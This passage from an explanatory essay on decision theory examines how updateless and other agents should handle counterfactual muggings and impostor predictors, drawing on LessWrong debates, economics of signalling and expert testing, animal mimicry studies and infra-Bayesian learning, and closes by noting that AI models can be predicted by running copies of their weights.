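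An updating agent might also pay because it suspects that it is a simulation. If the coin lands heads, Omega has to work out what the agent would have done on tails, and it might do so by simulating the agent and telling the simulation that the coin landed tails. An agent that hears "tails" then can't be sure it is the original. Let *s* be the probability that it is the simulation, and suppose it cares about the original's money. Paying is better when *s* × $10,000 is greater than (1 − *s*) × $100, or when *s* is above about 1%, so a con artist could try to get the $100 by convincing the agent that *s* is above that threshold.

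### How common must real predictors be?

One comment on *Counterfactual Mugging* compares the game to a lottery. A company is selling $100 tickets for a $10,000 prize, and only two tickets are left. You are away, so your friend Bob buys one for you, picks the losing one and asks for his $100 back. Most people would probably pay Bob, because the ticket was worth $5,000 when he bought it. But they would want to see the ticket if a stranger told them the same story.

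An updateless agent has to decide how to treat strangers like this before any of them turn up. Let *r* be the prior probability of dealing with a real predictor and *f* the prior probability of meeting a fake. A policy of paying earns $4,950 on average from a real predictor and loses $100 to a fake, so it is the better policy when:

*r* × $4,950 > *f* × $100

Real predictors must therefore be at least 2.02% as probable as fakes. The next table shows what an agent with a policy of paying would earn in total from 1,000 fakes and various numbers of real predictors.

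| Real predictors for every 1,000 fakes | Average total from a policy of paying |
|---|---|
| 1 | −$95,050 |
| 10 | −$50,500 |
| 20 | −$1,000 |
| 21 | +$3,950 |
| 100 | +$395,000 |

At the break-even point, about 98% of the strangers are frauds. Among those who ask for money, the share is about 99%, because a real Omega asks only on tails. An agent could therefore follow this policy correctly and still make nearly all its payments to frauds. An agent that suspects it is a simulation faces the same threshold if a real Omega runs one simulation on heads and none on tails.

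In the earlier example with three explanations, the invented priors made a trick 1,000 times as probable as a real predictor. An updateless agent with those priors should refuse everyone who merely tells the story. But it can treat some strangers differently, because a policy can specify what to do after each possible observation. Suppose every real predictor would pass a certain test and only one fake in 100 would. With one real predictor for every 1,000 fakes, a policy of paying only those who pass earns $4,950 from the real one and loses a total of $1,000 to the ten fakes who get through.

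Refusing to update doesn't by itself make an agent gullible. The agent can write its standards of evidence into the policy, and they work as well against ordinary impostors as they would for an agent that updates. When a reader of *Counterfactual Mugging* worried about committing to pay, the reply was that the commitment need only cover the exact situation described, not anyone who asks for $100. But the policy can refer only to what the agent observes, and a good enough fake looks the same as Omega.

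### A predictor that rewards refusal

Another comment on the same post introduced Nomega, which is as honest as Omega and just as good at prediction. Nomega asks the agent for no money and gives it no choice to make. It describes the counterfactual mugging, predicts what the agent would have done if Omega had asked it for $100, and gives the agent $10,000 only if it would have refused.

An updateless agent that considers both beings possible has to set the gain from one against the loss from the other. Let *n* be the prior probability of Nomega. Ignoring fakes, paying Omega is the better policy when:

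*r* × $4,950 > *n* × $10,000

Committing to pay is worthwhile only if Omega is at least 2.02 times as probable as Nomega. The comment turned this into a game with a magic box that releases Nomega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise. Anyone about to open the box should commit to paying if *p* is below about 33% and to refusing if it is higher.

Nobody has such a box, so the agent has to get the probabilities from somewhere else. In 2020 a LessWrong contributor, winwonce, in *All of winwonce's Comments + Replies*, considered an agent that gives each being a 50% chance:

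| Possibility | Probability | Policy of paying Omega | Policy of refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omega, heads | 25% | $10,000 | $0 |
| Omega, tails | 25% | −$100 | $0 |
| Nomega | 50% | $0 | $10,000 |
| Average | | $2,475 | $5,000 |

With this prior, UDT recommends refusing. That is a surprising result, since UDT's willingness to pay is one of the best-known things about it.

A UDT agent can't forget about Nomega once Omega is standing in front of it. It ignores the fact that the coin landed tails because its choice affects what it would have received on heads. Its choice also affects what it would have received from Nomega, so it has to ignore the fact that Nomega isn't there. An agent that updates could forget about Nomega, but it would also take account of the coin, and would refuse Omega for that reason.

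The commenter interstice, one of winwonce's critics, pointed out that an updateless agent often behaves as if it had updated. Suppose it sees a 75% chance of finding a sign that offers $5 for pressing a red button, and a 25% chance of finding one that offers $5 for pressing a green button. If it finds the green sign, it presses the green button. It still gives the red-sign world three times as much weight, but what it does after seeing a green sign has no effect in that world. Winwonce replied that the Nomega case is different because the agent's answer to Omega does affect what happens in Nomega's world.

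This is why tests that catch impostors don't help here. If the agent insists on a stricter test before paying, fewer fakes will collect $100, but Nomega will still reward an agent that would have refused an Omega who passed. The calculation depends on how probable Omega's world was to begin with, and evidence that arrives with Omega can't change that, even if it shows that the agent is in Omega's world.

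### Do the imaginary predictors cancel out?

LessWrong contributors argued about this in June 2010. One reported that Nesov, whose post had started the discussion of counterfactual muggings, didn't know how he would respond to Omega in real life. People who are ready to pay Omegas will lose out if they live among Nomegas, and nobody knows whether Omegas or Nomegas are more common.

Nesov answered that the absence of Nomegas is part of the thought experiment, and that observations could hardly establish it. Omega would have to prove not just that there are no Nomegas nearby, but that Nomega never had any real chance of existing, which would be hard even for Omega.

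A more hopeful reply was that for every being that rewards refusal, we can imagine an opposite one that rewards payment. If we have no reason to think either is more probable, their effects cancel. The agent then has to consider only Omega and the ordinary fakes, so the 2.02% rule applies again.

However, the cancellation would have to be very precise. Suppose the imaginary beings that reward refusal are together a million times as probable as Omega, as are those that reward payment, and $10,000 is at stake each time. A difference of one part in two million between the two groups' probabilities would be enough to reverse the agent's decision. The contributor who proposed the argument was also uneasy about this, especially when the stakes are high.

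Omega should also have an opposite, a being that tells the same story but does nothing for agents that would pay, and tosses a coin to decide whether to give $10,000 to an agent that would refuse. Refusing would earn an average of $5,000 from this being, slightly more than the $4,950 that a policy of paying earns from Omega, so if the two were equally probable, the agent should refuse. The contributor excluded this being because it lies about its own rules, while Omega is defined as honest.

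An agent that meets real strangers can't simply assume that none of them are lying. But it has some reason to think this sort of liar is rare, because people who pose as Omega usually want to take $100, and few would secretly give $10,000 to those who refuse. In practice, plain fakes are probably a much bigger worry than Omega's opposite.

### Is Nomega harder to describe?

The commenter interstice defended paying by arguing that Omega is simpler than Nomega. A full description of Nomega must also include the reason it cares about how agents respond to Omega, of all the things it might reward. Suppose describing Omega takes 1,000 bits and this reason takes another 100. Under the usual complexity penalty, which halves the prior for each extra bit, Nomega is then about 10^30 times less probable.

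winwonce objected that Nomega needn't simulate a meeting with Omega, since it is often possible to predict what a program will do without running it. But interstice's argument doesn't depend on simulation. However Nomega makes the prediction, its description has to refer to Omega somehow. The argument also has plenty of room for error, because two extra bits would already make Omega four times as probable as Nomega, well above the required 2.02.

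A large enough reward can outweigh the complexity penalty, as in Pascal's mugging, unless the agent limits how much anything can be worth. For example, if Nomega is 10^30 times less probable than Omega but pays about 10^34 dollars instead of $10,000, refusal is the better policy again.

In later replies to winwonce, Nesov took a different approach. He argued that if arbitrary Nomegas are allowed, nobody can calculate anything, so the thought experiment has to exclude them. He also suggested making the calculation manageable by judging the policy from an imaginary state of knowledge in which the agent knows it is dealing with Omega but doesn't know how the coin landed. An agent that knew a Nomega was operating would refuse on the same principle.

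This rule is attractive for an agent worried about con artists, because the agent could use everything it has learned about the stranger and ignore only the coin toss. But Nesov acknowledged that UDT gives no reason to forget the coin and remember Omega, since UDT is meant to make the agent set aside all of its knowledge. The rule is therefore an addition to UDT, and someone has to decide which facts the agent should ignore.

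### Lizard worlds

Even if the complexity argument disposes of Nomega, it does less against beings whose rewards have nothing in particular to do with Omega. Demski (2024), in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, imagines an agent whose prior gives it a 50% chance of living in a world of lizards instead of on Earth. The lizards admire agents that update on evidence, and richly reward anyone whose policy is the one an updating agent would follow. (The policy doesn't have to match on the lizards' own offer, which is itself a kind of counterfactual mugging.)

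The agent then finds itself on Earth, sees no lizards, and meets a genuine Omega. It refuses to pay if the lizards' reward is large enough. Years of further evidence that it lives on Earth would not change its decision, because it chose a single policy for both worlds.

The lizards don't need to be close to 50% probable. If they were 1,000 times less probable than Omega, a reward of $5 million would be enough. "Agents that update" is a fairly simple description that doesn't mention Omega, so describing the lizards may not take many extra bits.

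Demski's lizards happen to make the agent safe from anyone who tries the counterfactual mugging. Other imaginary beings would make it vulnerable. If the prior contained a world that richly rewards generosity to strangers in every other world, the agent might pay a man even after catching him with a two-tailed coin. A con artist who knew of such a quirk in the agent's prior could exploit it without faking anything.

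Some readers of the essay doubted that UDT is especially vulnerable. They argued that an agent that updates could also start out convinced that God will reward it after death for not eating apples, and would then avoid apples all its life. Demski agreed that this is a real problem for updating agents, but argued that UDT has both this problem and the lizard problem. Nothing an agent sees in its lifetime is evidence against rewards in heaven, but an updating agent could look around and become convinced that it isn't in a lizard world.

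Another reader suggested that worlds with the opposite incentives would cancel the lizards out. Demski conceded overstating the case, but still thought that with a broad prior not designed to avoid the problem, imaginary worlds would influence UDT more than the facts in front of it in many situations.

UDT can learn well when the value of each possible world depends only on what happens in that world. Demski gave the example of an AI that thinks rainbows and puppies are equally likely to be what matters, and will find out which before it acts. If rainbows are what matters, a world full of rainbows is worth 100. If puppies are, a world full of puppies is worth 90. The table gives the average value of each policy, first when only the contents of the AI's own world count, and then when what the AI would have made in the other world counts too.

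| Policy | Only its own world counts | Both worlds count |
|---|---|---|
| Find out, then make what matters | 95 | 95 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |

In the last column, the AI does best by making rainbows even after it learns that only puppies matter. Demski calls such hypotheses "nosy neighbors". Nomega and the lizards are also nosy, since they reward the agent for what it does somewhere else. The real Omega is nosy too, because it pays on heads for what the agent would do on tails. A designer can't delete every nosy hypothesis from the prior without losing the money UDT was supposed to earn.

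### Letting the agent change its mind about its prior

The agent's designers may also leave con artists out of the prior altogether, because con artists never occurred to them. If the agent sticks rigidly to that prior, it will pay every fake who asks. Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, call such an agent closed-minded. Their alternative is an agent that revises its prior whenever it becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered. It works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had known of that possibility, then follows the best policy according to that prior.

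This is different from ordinary updating. An open-minded agent that first hears of con artists should ask how common it would have expected them to be had it thought of them earlier, and refuse to pay if real predictors are less than 2.02% as probable as con artists. It should ignore how the coin landed, because it always knew the coin could land tails.

Macé and colleagues illustrate the idea with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or "dare" to drive on. A predictor moves first, after foreseeing how Alice will respond. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would drive on regardless, and dares if Alice would give way. A "crazy" predictor dares whatever Alice is going to do. Alice's results are:

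| Alice's policy | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Always dare | 0 | −10 |
| Swerve if the predictor dares | −1 | −1 |

If Alice knows about both types of predictor, she should always dare unless the chance of a crazy one is above 10%. But suppose that crazy predictors have never occurred to her. She plans to dare and expects the predictor to swerve. When it drives straight at her instead, she realises that it might be crazy. If she is closed-minded, she drives on and may well crash. If she is open-minded and decides that she should have given crazy predictors more than a 10% chance all along, she swerves.

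A normal predictor can exploit this. It knows that if it dares, Alice will think it may be crazy and give way, so it dares and wins. This imposture is unusual because a predictor with real powers is faking a lack of restraint. Macé and colleagues prove that in some games no agent can both avoid this sort of exploitation and follow the policy that looks best under its revised prior. They would accept being exploited sometimes, because the alternative in this example is to keep driving at a predictor that may really be crazy.

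A con artist could exploit this too, by explaining the counterfactual mugging to an agent that has never heard of it. The agent is then aware of a new possibility and must decide how probable it should have thought real Omegas were. If it gives "genuine" and "fake" equal probabilities for lack of a better estimate, the probability of a real predictor is far above the 2.02% threshold, and the agent will pay. Macé and colleagues use equal probabilities only as an unrealistic illustration, and suggest thinking instead about the processes that produce the kinds of agents one might meet. For a stranger who asks for $100, that would mean comparing how common swindlers are with how common perfect predictors are.

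### Is open-mindedness just another way to be exploited?

In the comments on *Open-minded updatelessness*, one critic argued that the proposal doesn't solve the original problem. Someone could make a threat that an open-minded agent had never imagined, and the agent would give in once its awareness grew to include it. Agents would then race to commit to outrageous behavior so that others would have to take it into account.

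Macé and colleagues replied that others can profit only by telling the agent things it would have wanted to know from the start. If Alice had always known that some predictors are crazy, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have taken advantage of that too. The critic still asked how this was any better than ordinary exploitation, since anyone who gives in to threats can say they would have planned to do so if they had known the threats were coming.

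The reply seems right about Alice's beliefs if she revises her prior correctly, but it is less reassuring if a manipulator can also influence how she revises it. Seeing one car drive straight at her may lead her to overestimate how common crazy predictors are, just as hearing one vivid story may lead her to overestimate how common Omegas are.

Another suggestion in the discussion was that Alice should reserve some probability from the beginning for "all my specific hypotheses are wrong". Macé and colleagues agreed that this could prevent some bad commitments. It wouldn't help her decide what to do once she had thought of a specific new hypothesis, but an agent that did the same would be less likely to promise its money to every Omega before it had heard of con artists.

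### Learning slowly

Demski wants the agent to go further and eventually accept ordinary evidence too, because otherwise it could keep paying for the same coin toss. Suppose Omega returns a week after the first counterfactual mugging and asks for another $100 for that toss. It says it will return every week forever, and that if the coin had landed heads, it would have brought $10,000 each time. The amounts are the same as before, so an updateless agent that paid once will pay every week. An impostor could invent a single coin toss and collect $5,200 a year from such an agent.

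Demski's remedy is a time lag. The agent always follows the policy that looks best according to what it believed at some earlier time, and that earlier time moves forward as the agent gets older. An agent with a lag of one year would judge policies by its beliefs from a year ago, so it could use what it had learned by then about Omega's honesty while still ignoring a coin that landed this morning. It would eventually stop caring about the lizards, and it would stop paying for any particular toss after a year, which limits the impostor to about 52 payments.

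Another way to limit the loss is to treat the agent's choice as a bargain between its heads self and its tails self. In Demski's example, each starts with $500 and Omega makes five visits. Instead of maximising the average, the agent maximises the product of what the two end up with:

| Visits on which the agent pays | Wealth on heads | Wealth on tails | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 | $500 | 250,000 |
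| 1 | $10,500 | $400 | 4,200,000 |
| 2 | $20,500 | $300 | 6,150,000 |
| 3 | $30,500 | $200 | 6,100,000 |
| 4 | $40,500 | $100 | 4,050,000 |
| 5 | $50,500 | $0 | 0 |

The agent pays twice and then stops, so an impostor would get $200 instead of $500. Demski presents this as a toy calculation, and it depends on some generous assumptions, including that the heads self has a claim to the tails self's money.

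The obvious objection to learning at any speed is that the agent will expect to regret it. Judged by its current beliefs, a future self that has stopped paying will turn down good bets, so the agent has a reason to rewrite itself to never learn. Demski raises this objection in an imaginary dialogue and replies that it assumes the prior is good. Suppose an AI's designers have narrowed the right prior down to two candidates and can't tell which is correct, but the AI will be able to. They would surely want it to find out and switch to the correct one, especially if acting on a mixture of the two would be disastrous.

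Nobody has a general rule for which facts the agent should learn from and which it should ignore. In a December 2025 comment on *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT*, a reader argues that an agent can't be perfectly updateless and also learn. The reader proposes that the agent stay updateless about physical events, such as a coin toss, but learn about logic and mathematics. It would then stop paying a stranger whose story depended on a digit of pi once it learned the digit. The reader expects this to lead to something like Demski's slow learning, but has not proved it. Whether a stranger is lying is a physical fact, though, so the agent would still need to decide before the stranger arrived what proof to demand.

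## What happens when impostors adapt to the agent's rule?

A good enough impostor may be able to supply whatever proof the agent demands. An agent's choice can depend only on its observations and its own random draws. If an impostor produces exactly the observations a real predictor would, the agent will accept both with the same probability, whichever decision theory it follows.

When a fake is nearly perfect, the agent has only a slight advantage. Suppose a real predictor always passes the agent's checks, a fake passes them 95% of the time, and the two are otherwise identical. Then no rule can accept real predictors more than five percentage points more often than fakes. Kavaler and Smorodinsky find the same limit when they compare two experts. Their test has to be inconclusive if the experts always agree. They also prove that a test that never prefers the wrong expert can guarantee a verdict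 only when each expert's theory rules out the records the other expects.

An agent that loses money to perfect imitations can look for something the fakes can't imitate, play for smaller stakes, or turn everyone away, which also means giving up whatever the real predictors would have paid.

### When fakes decide whether to turn up

The calculations so far have used a fixed number of fakes for each real predictor. But con artists go where they can make money, so their number depends partly on how the agent treats strangers. In a simple game with invented figures, accepting a real predictor's offer earns the agent $1,000, while accepting a fake's offer costs it $100, which the fake keeps. The agent can't tell the two apart, and posing as a predictor costs a fake *c* in props, travel and time.

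If the agent accepts strangers with probability *a*, a fake makes *a* × $100 − *c* on average. Fakes therefore stay away if *a* is less than *c* / $100.

| Cost of posing | Fakes stay away if the agent accepts | Gain per real predictor if the agent can bind itself | Gain if it can't |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | less than 1% of strangers | almost $10 | $0 |
| $50 | less than 50% of strangers | almost $500 | $0 |
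| More than $100 | any number | $1,000 | $1,000 |

When posing as a predictor takes little effort, an agent that can't commit to a rule gains nothing on average from accepting strangers. Once the fakes have gone, everyone who turns up is genuine, so the agent is tempted to accept them all, and the fakes come back. They keep coming until there are ten for every real predictor, when the agent would lose as much to the ten fakes as it would gain from the real one.

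Updateless decision theory (UDT) has an advantage here because an agent that follows it can keep refusing 99% of strangers even when it knows they are all genuine, provided its prior accounted for how impostors would respond to a more lenient policy.

An agent can sometimes earn more by accepting fakes than by keeping them out. If there are only five would-be fakes for each real predictor, an agent that accepts everyone makes $500 per real predictor. When posing costs $1, that is 50 times what the agent would earn by keeping the fakes out.

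The safe acceptance rate depends on the impostor's cost per attempt. Props that cost $50 but can be reused on 1,000 agents cost 5 cents per attempt, which lowers the safe acceptance rate from 50% to 0.05%. The agent also has to keep its random draw unpredictable, because a fake who could foresee the draw would turn up only when the agent was going to accept.

A test can discourage fakes without catching any. If only one fake in 200 would pass, a fake earns 50 cents on average from an agent that accepts everyone who passes, less than the $1 it costs to pose. The earlier rule that a test is worth paying for only if its result could change the agent's decision leaves out this benefit. But the agent has to keep testing after the fakes have gone, when every result is a pass and the test looks like a waste of money.

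Some faking may continue even under the best test. In *Test Design Under Falsification*, Skreta and Perez-Richet study people who can pay to falsify what a test measures. When they can do this secretly, even the test that is best for the person relying on the results is inefficient and can lead to a lot of costly falsification. So an agent that discovers a few successful fakes shouldn't assume that a stricter test would serve it better.

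### Impostors who choose their offers

A dishonest stranger who really can predict may make only the offers that will work on a particular agent. *Bets and updating*, a LessWrong post, begins with a man offering you a bet on an election. You think each candidate has a 50% chance. He will pay you $20 if the first candidate wins, and you will pay him $10 if the second one does. The bet looks worth $5 to you, but people who offer large bets often know something you don't, so perhaps you should revise your estimate and decline.

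The post then supposes that the offer comes from one of two superintelligences, who both know who will win the election and how you will respond to any bet. Omega mainly wants your money, so it offers only bets you will accept and lose. Omicron mainly wants to mislead you, so it offers only bets you will refuse while drawing the wrong conclusion about the election. To be safe from both, you have to refuse the bet and leave your estimate unchanged, even though the bet is a good one by that estimate.

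One commenter pointed out that this awkward position would never arise, because good enough predictors would foresee your response, see nothing to gain from approaching you, and leave you alone. However, the policy would also make you turn down good bets from honest strangers and learn nothing from well-informed ones.

### Signals that cost fakes more

A burden on impostors helps the agent most if real predictors don't have to bear it too. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) is the classic analysis of such signals. Employers can't see how able applicants are, but education takes able people less effort. If employers pay enough extra for a long education, able people will find it worthwhile and others won't, even if the education teaches nothing useful.

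A deposit can work the same way. Suppose a stranger leaves $500 with a third party and forfeits it if a sealed forecast is wrong. A real predictor who is wrong 1% of the time loses $5 on average. Someone who guesses loses $250 on average, more than the $100 they could gain. A flat entrance fee of $100 would also keep guessers away, but every real predictor would have to pay it in full.

A deposit doesn't deter people who sincerely overrate their own powers or those who can rig the forecast, and neither do the contracts that screen out ignorant forecasters. The deposit also has to be large enough that losing it would hurt. *Bets and updating* notes that anyone who changes their mind because a stranger offers a five-cent bet is very easy to fool.

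### Mimicry in nature

Many animals face a similar problem. The cleaner wrasse is a small reef fish that eats parasites off larger fish, which invite it to clean them by posing. The false cleanerfish looks much the same but bites pieces out of their fins. *Who Resembles Whom* reports that a victim sometimes poses for the same false cleaner several times in quick succession, and gets bitten each time, before it learns to stay away. Experienced fish can tell the two species apart, and avoid or attack the impostor.

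*The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins* describes earlier observations near Okinawa, where the false cleanerfish fed mainly on the tentacles of tubeworms. According to the paper's full title, it turns to biting fins when food on the sea floor is scarce. In the entry game, an impostor likewise gives up whatever it could have earned honestly, so an agent should expect more fakes when honest work is hard to find.

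According to *How Signaling Games Explain Mimicry at Many Levels*, harmless animals that imitate dangerous ones benefit less as they become more common, because predators have less reason to heed the warning.

Biologists use signal detection theory to work out how cautious an animal should be. In the version in *Signal detection models as contextual bandits* (Sherratt and O'Neill, 2023), an animal benefits from accepting a good signaller and is harmed by accepting a bad one. It should weigh the benefit against the harm by the same rule the agent already uses for its own possible gain and loss, so the best response to the same signaller depends on how common bad ones are.

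Sherratt and O'Neill gave 36 volunteers a series of 50 grey circles to accept or reject. A good circle earned a point and a bad one cost a point. The good ones tended to be darker, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white). In the hard version, good circles averaged 115 and bad ones 140, with a standard deviation of 25. In the easy version, the averages were 90 and 165. The best rule for someone who knows these figures is:

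| Share of good circles | Hard version: accept anything darker than | Easy version: accept anything darker than |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 149 | 135 |
| 30% | 106 | 120 |

In the hard version, the agent does best to accept a circle that looks exactly like an average bad one when most circles are good, and to reject one that looks like an average good one when most are bad. The thresholds for these two cases are much closer together in the easy version, so an agent with better evidence doesn't need to know as precisely how common fakes are.

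The volunteers had to discover all this as they went along and didn't start with the best threshold. They learned whether a circle was good only if they accepted it. An agent that rejects every stranger has the same problem, because it will never find out that the fakes have left.

Reed warblers do seem to notice when their impostors leave. Cuckoos lay eggs in their nests, and the warblers may end up raising a cuckoo instead of their own young. At Wicken Fen in England, the share of nests with a cuckoo's egg fell from 24% in 1985 to 1% in 2012. Thorogood and Davies (2013), in *Reed Warbler Hosts Fine-Tune their Defenses*, report what the warblers did when researchers slipped model eggs into their nests:

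| Years | Rejected eggs that looked wrong | Rejected eggs that looked like their own |
|---|---|---|
| 1985–86 | 31 of 42 | 1 of 25 |
| 1997 | 32 of 126 | 6 of 39 |
| 2012 | 11 of 59 | 3 of 26 |

The warblers also mobbed model cuckoos less often, while their response to models of other enemies stayed the same. They had good reason to be less suspicious, because in 8 of the 17 cases in 1985–86 where warblers threw out a model egg, they lost or damaged at least one of their own.

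The warblers nearly always accepted good imitations of their eggs, but did so less often when they had other reasons to be suspicious. In 1985–86, pairs that had just seen a model cuckoo at the nest rejected 9 of 23 eggs that looked like their own. The agent can similarly become more cautious whenever it hears of fakes nearby, even if a particular stranger seems faultless.

Some predators taste their prey before deciding whether to eat it. *Avian predators taste reject mimetic prey in relation to their signal reliability* found that birds did this most when 40% or 60% of the prey were mimics, and least when mimics were rare or very common. The agent's tests were also most valuable when impostors were neither rare nor very common, and the agent was least sure what to do.

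### Making fraud unprofitable

Playing for small stakes deters fakes just as well as accepting strangers at random. If posing costs $50, the agent can scale the $100 offer down to just under $50, so a fake can't recover the cost. The agent then earns almost $500 from every real predictor who agrees, the same average as before, and doesn't have to keep a random draw secret. But the limit must apply to the total a stranger can take, because a fake who has paid the cost once could play for small stakes many times.

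The agent can also ask the predictor to pay first. If a stranger charges $100 to open a sealed box that supposedly contains $10,000, the agent can suggest that the stranger open the box, keep $100 and hand over the other $9,900. A real predictor loses nothing by agreeing, but a fake has no prize to deduct the fee from. If the stranger insists on seeing the agent's money, a third party can hold the $100 and release it only if the box contains the $10,000.

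Neither method works in the counterfactual mugging, because there is no prize when the coin lands tails. Even if Omega returns every week with a new coin, the agent can't refuse to pay until it has received something. Omega pays on heads only if the agent would have paid on tails, so an agent that waits would never receive its first payment.

The agent therefore has to risk some money, but it can decide in advance how much. Suppose it pays $100 each time it hears "tails", up to a fixed limit, until the stranger first pays out.

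| Limit | Most that a fake can take | Chance that a real Omega reaches the limit without paying |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $100 | 50% |
| $300 | $300 | 12.5% |
| $500 | $500 | 3.1% |
| $1,000 | $1,000 | 0.1% |

After the first payout, the agent can add its winnings to the limit. Even in a long con, it could then lose no more than the original $500 or $1,000 overall.

An impostor can get around the limit by returning under a new name. The agent can prevent this if a new identity costs more than the limit, for instance because strangers must register with someone who checks who they are. Otherwise, it needs a single limit for all strangers together. That caps its total loss, but the first few impostors may use up the limit before a real Omega arrives.

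### Advice that does no harm

Some economists now look for ways to use an expert's advice safely instead of trying to identify fakes. Echenique and Shmaya, in *You won't harm me if you fool me*, consider someone who already has a theory of how events unfold and meets an expert with a different one. Their test always passes a true theory, and a false theory can pass only if acting on it would do no substantial harm compared with acting on the original theory.

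The test uses the likelihood ratio between the agent's theory and the stranger's. Suppose the agent thinks that half of all players take one box, and the stranger says that 75% do. If 75 of the first 100 players take one box, the results are about 480,000 times more probable under the stranger's theory than under the agent's. If only 52 do, the results are about 200,000 times less probable under the stranger's theory, and the stranger is on course to fail the test.

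Suppose the agent's theory is correct. A rival theory that keeps making importantly different forecasts will eventually look very implausible and fail. A rival that survives must end up making almost the same forecasts, so it hardly matters which one the agent follows, and this is roughly why passing is harmless.

Olszewski and Peski explain that the test behind this guarantee gives its verdict only after an infinite record, measures harm by the agent's original theory, and compares payoffs for an agent with almost unlimited patience. If the original theory was wrong, advice that seems harmless under it could still harm the agent. Echenique and Shmaya show that if many people with different initial theories use such tests, they may collectively reject most theories, including true ones, although some versions of the test avoid this.

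Sandroni (2014), in *At Least Do No Harm*, shows how to get a similar result with only one event to judge by. The right incentives lead informed experts to report honestly and ignorant ones to repeat what the principal already believed. As a simple illustration, suppose the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that a player will take one box. It pays the expert $100 times the improvement in squared error over that forecast:

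- expert says 50%: $0, whatever happens
- expert says 90% and the player takes one box: gains $24
- expert says 90% and the player takes both: loses $56

An expert who knows that the true probability is 90% can expect to make $16. An ignorant expert who assumes the worst case will say 50%, because any other answer could lose money. A reckless ignorant expert might still say 90%, so the method depends on ignorant experts being cautious.

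Olszewski and Peski propose putting the expert on probation. The expert chooses a grace period, after which the agent dismisses them as soon as its average earnings, including the expert's pay, fall below what it would have earned alone. The expert receives a small share of the gains as an incentive to give good advice. In the long run, an ignorant expert can't reduce the agent's average earnings.

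Losses during the grace period don't affect an average over an infinite future, but they matter to an agent that values earlier payoffs more than later ones. Olszewski and Peski prove that no contract meets all their aims for an agent that discounts the future at a fixed rate. If the expert's share is small, the expert loses too little by giving bad advice, and if it is large, the agent gives away too much of the benefit. Good contracts become possible again as the agent becomes more patient, provided it can rehire an expert after a period without one.

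These methods suit a weather forecaster better than Omega, because the weather doesn't depend on how the agent responds to forecasts. Olszewski and Peski mention a related result, Hannan's 1957 theorem, which implies that someone with several sources of advice can do about as well in the long run as by always following the best one. But the comparison treats past events as fixed. Suppose an agent plays Newcomb's problem every day and compares what it earned with what the other choice would have earned from the same boxes. Taking both will always come out $1,000 ahead. If the agent learns from this comparison, it will end up taking both boxes and miss the million that a real predictor would have given it for taking one.

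### Planning for the worst case

Infra-Bayesianism, a framework that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced in 2020, allows for predictors that respond to the agent's policy. An ordinary Bayesian gives every hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can leave some hypotheses without probabilities and judge each policy by the worst of them:

value of a policy = the lowest expected payoff under any hypothesis in the set

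The agent then chooses the policy with the highest value. It will get at least that value on average, as long as the truth is in the set.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) built the first working learner of this kind and tested it on several small problems. In one, the agent chose between two levers. The chance of a reward was between 30% and 70% for the first lever and between 40% and 80% for the second, and an unknown, possibly hostile process reset both chances before every pull. The agent always chose the second lever, which guaranteed it at least a 40% chance of reward on each pull. It would keep choosing that lever even if the first one kept producing more rewards, because an opponent could be using those rewards as bait. The ordinary agents in the comparison had poorer worst-case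 results, but Aryal and colleagues had made each of them certain of one extreme possibility. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian agent that considered all the permitted chances equally likely would also have chosen the second lever.

Another experiment used Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 in the opaque one, so one-boxing pays more on average if the predictor is more than 55% accurate. The agent switched strategies at that threshold. But it knew the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment didn't test whether it could cope with a fake predictor.

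In the most informative experiment, an agent had to find out which of two levers gave a reward 70% of the time and which gave one 30% of the time. In a risky world, the 70% lever was also a trap, with a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world, while ordinary Bayesian agents started with a definite estimate. Regret measures how far an agent fell short of the best policy for someone who knew everything about the world.

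| Worlds that were risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian that expected 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent's caution protected it against having a bad prior. In dangerous surroundings, it did as well as a Bayesian with the right prior and far better than one with the wrong prior. But in mostly safe surroundings, the same caution made its median regret about 100 times that of the Bayesian, equivalent to pulling the worse lever 99 times.

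The cost is even higher with fake predictors. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about Newcomb's boxes and gives neither a probability:

| Choice | Real predictor | Fake with an empty box | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box B alone | $1,000,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 |

The agent takes both boxes, however impressive the stranger's record, unless the evidence completely rules out a fake. The possibility of a fake also changes the agent's choice in the counterfactual mugging. The framework's update rule counts what a policy would have earned in situations that the agent now knows didn't happen. So an agent that is sure Omega is honest still values a policy of paying at the full $4,950 after the coin lands tails, and it pays. If it adds a fake to its set of hypotheses, the worst case for paying becomes a loss of $100, and it refuses.

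An infra-Bayesian agent can do better by limiting the probability that the predictor is real to a range instead of leaving it completely open. If it is confident that the probability is at least 0.5%, taking only box B yields an average of $5,000 in the worst case, while taking both boxes still yields $1,000. The agent therefore takes only box B, as it would with any lower limit above 0.1%. But if it bases that limit on how many past strangers were genuine, the limit may soon be out of date, because trusting strangers attracts more fakes.

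## What changes when the agent being predicted is an AI model?

Earlier calculations assumed a one-in-a-million chance that a predictor is genuine, which is reasonable if the agent is a person. An AI model, however, is a file of numbers, called weights, and a program that uses them to turn an input into an output. Anyone who has the weights can run the model on Newcomb's problem, see what it picks, and fill box B to match. Neal notes that digital computers are designed to allow exact copying, whereas quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person. If the model's inputs are also digital, a faster computer can finish running the copy before the original starts to deliberate.

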